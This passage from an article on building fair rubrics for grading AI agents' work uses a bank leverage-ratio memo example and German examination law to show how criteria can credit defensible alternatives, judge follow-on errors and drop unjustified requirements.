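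The simplest fix is to state the requirement in the request. If the watchlist request says "subtract cash from debt", the 3.0 criterion becomes fair and can stay as it is.

The author can instead add evidence to the files, such as the earlier memos that show how the bank calculates leverage. The criterion can stay in this case too, but only if an outsider who reads those memos also gets 3.0.

If the convention appears in neither place, the rubric should credit the alternatives. A repaired criterion would accept 3.0 or 3.75, as long as the memo states which ratio it uses. The rubric author could also give a point for noting that the other ratio would reverse the recommendation. The task doesn't ask for this, but the criterion is fair because an analyst should know that lenders use both ratios. PRBench similarly has criteria for handling uncertainty, which cover stating assumptions and presenting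 alternative scenarios.

One of RubricCraft's spreadsheet tasks shows why a rubric needs to state acceptable alternatives explicitly. An agent had to fix a workbook's errors, including typed-in values that should be formulas. It replaced a typed-in rate of 0.053 with a link to another cell containing the same value. The benchmark's checker counted this as an unwanted change, one of several for which it failed the workbook. RubricCraft's rubric listed equivalent links as acceptable, and the judge gave the workbook full marks.

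Human graders face a similar rule under German examination law. Nagl explains that an examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued legal solution wrong, but can still give fewer points for a weak argument.

The same law forbids examiners to count an error twice, which suggests a fourth repair, judging later steps by whether they follow from the agent's own earlier choice. The original watchlist rubric deducts 3 points from a gross memo for its ratio and another 5 for its recommendation, even though the recommendation follows from the ratio. A repaired criterion would award the points for the recommendation if it is the one that the memo's own ratio implies.

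This gets harder when an early choice removes a later step. In Nagl's example, the first question is worth 4 points, and the second, worth 6, arises only if the candidate answers the first a certain way. Suppose the watchlist request also asked for a monitoring plan for any borrower added to the list, with the points split the same way. A memo that keeps the borrower off the list needs no plan. Scoring it out of 10 would cap it at 40%, while scoring it out of 4 could give it full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases. Nagl also warns that a judge must not pick the highest-scoring path through an answer that contradicts itself. A memo that argues for both ratios without choosing one shouldn't earn the points for each.

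An examiner can give credit for later steps that follow correctly from an early error, because the exam is assessing the candidate. But a bank has to act on the memo, and a recommendation that follows from a wrong ratio is still wrong. Credit for later steps helps show where an agent failed, but it shouldn't be enough to pass a memo with a basic error.

The last way to fix a criterion is to drop it. Suppose the analyst added "Contains no forecast" because the manager struck the forecast out of the first draft. No file explains the deletion, and a careful outsider might include a useful forecast. The analyst should remove the criterion unless the manager can give a reason that belongs in the request or the files.

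These repairs produce two versions of the watchlist rubric, one for when the request or the files reveal the convention and one for when they don't.

| Criterion (invented) | Points if the task reveals the convention | Points if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Takes debt, cash and earnings from this year's accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Subtracts cash from debt, then divides correctly | 4 | – |
| Uses net or gross debt, says which, and divides correctly | – | 3 |
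| Makes the recommendation that its own ratio implies | 3 | 3 |
| Notes that the other ratio would reverse the recommendation | – | 1 |

The four memos compared earlier would then score as follows, assuming each says which ratio it uses and none mentions the other.

| Memo | Original rubric | Convention revealed | Convention not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net debt, 3.0, not listed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
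| Gross debt, 3.75, listed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gross debt over last year's earnings, 3.0, not listed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Net debt with a division error, 3.6, listed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the same pass mark of 0.7, a memo with a basic error fails under both repaired rubrics. The gross memo passes only when the agent had no way to learn the convention, and that pass shows sound analysis but doesn't establish readiness for this bank.

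A repaired rubric can still miss a sound approach that its author didn't foresee. For instance, an agent might subtract only the cash that the borrower doesn't need for daily operations, and explain why. Nagl recommends sending such answers to the examiner instead of letting the model judge decide. If the examiner changes the rubric, every answer graded under the old version needs regrading on the changed criteria. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors, so developers who adopt these repairs should check some verdicts by hand.
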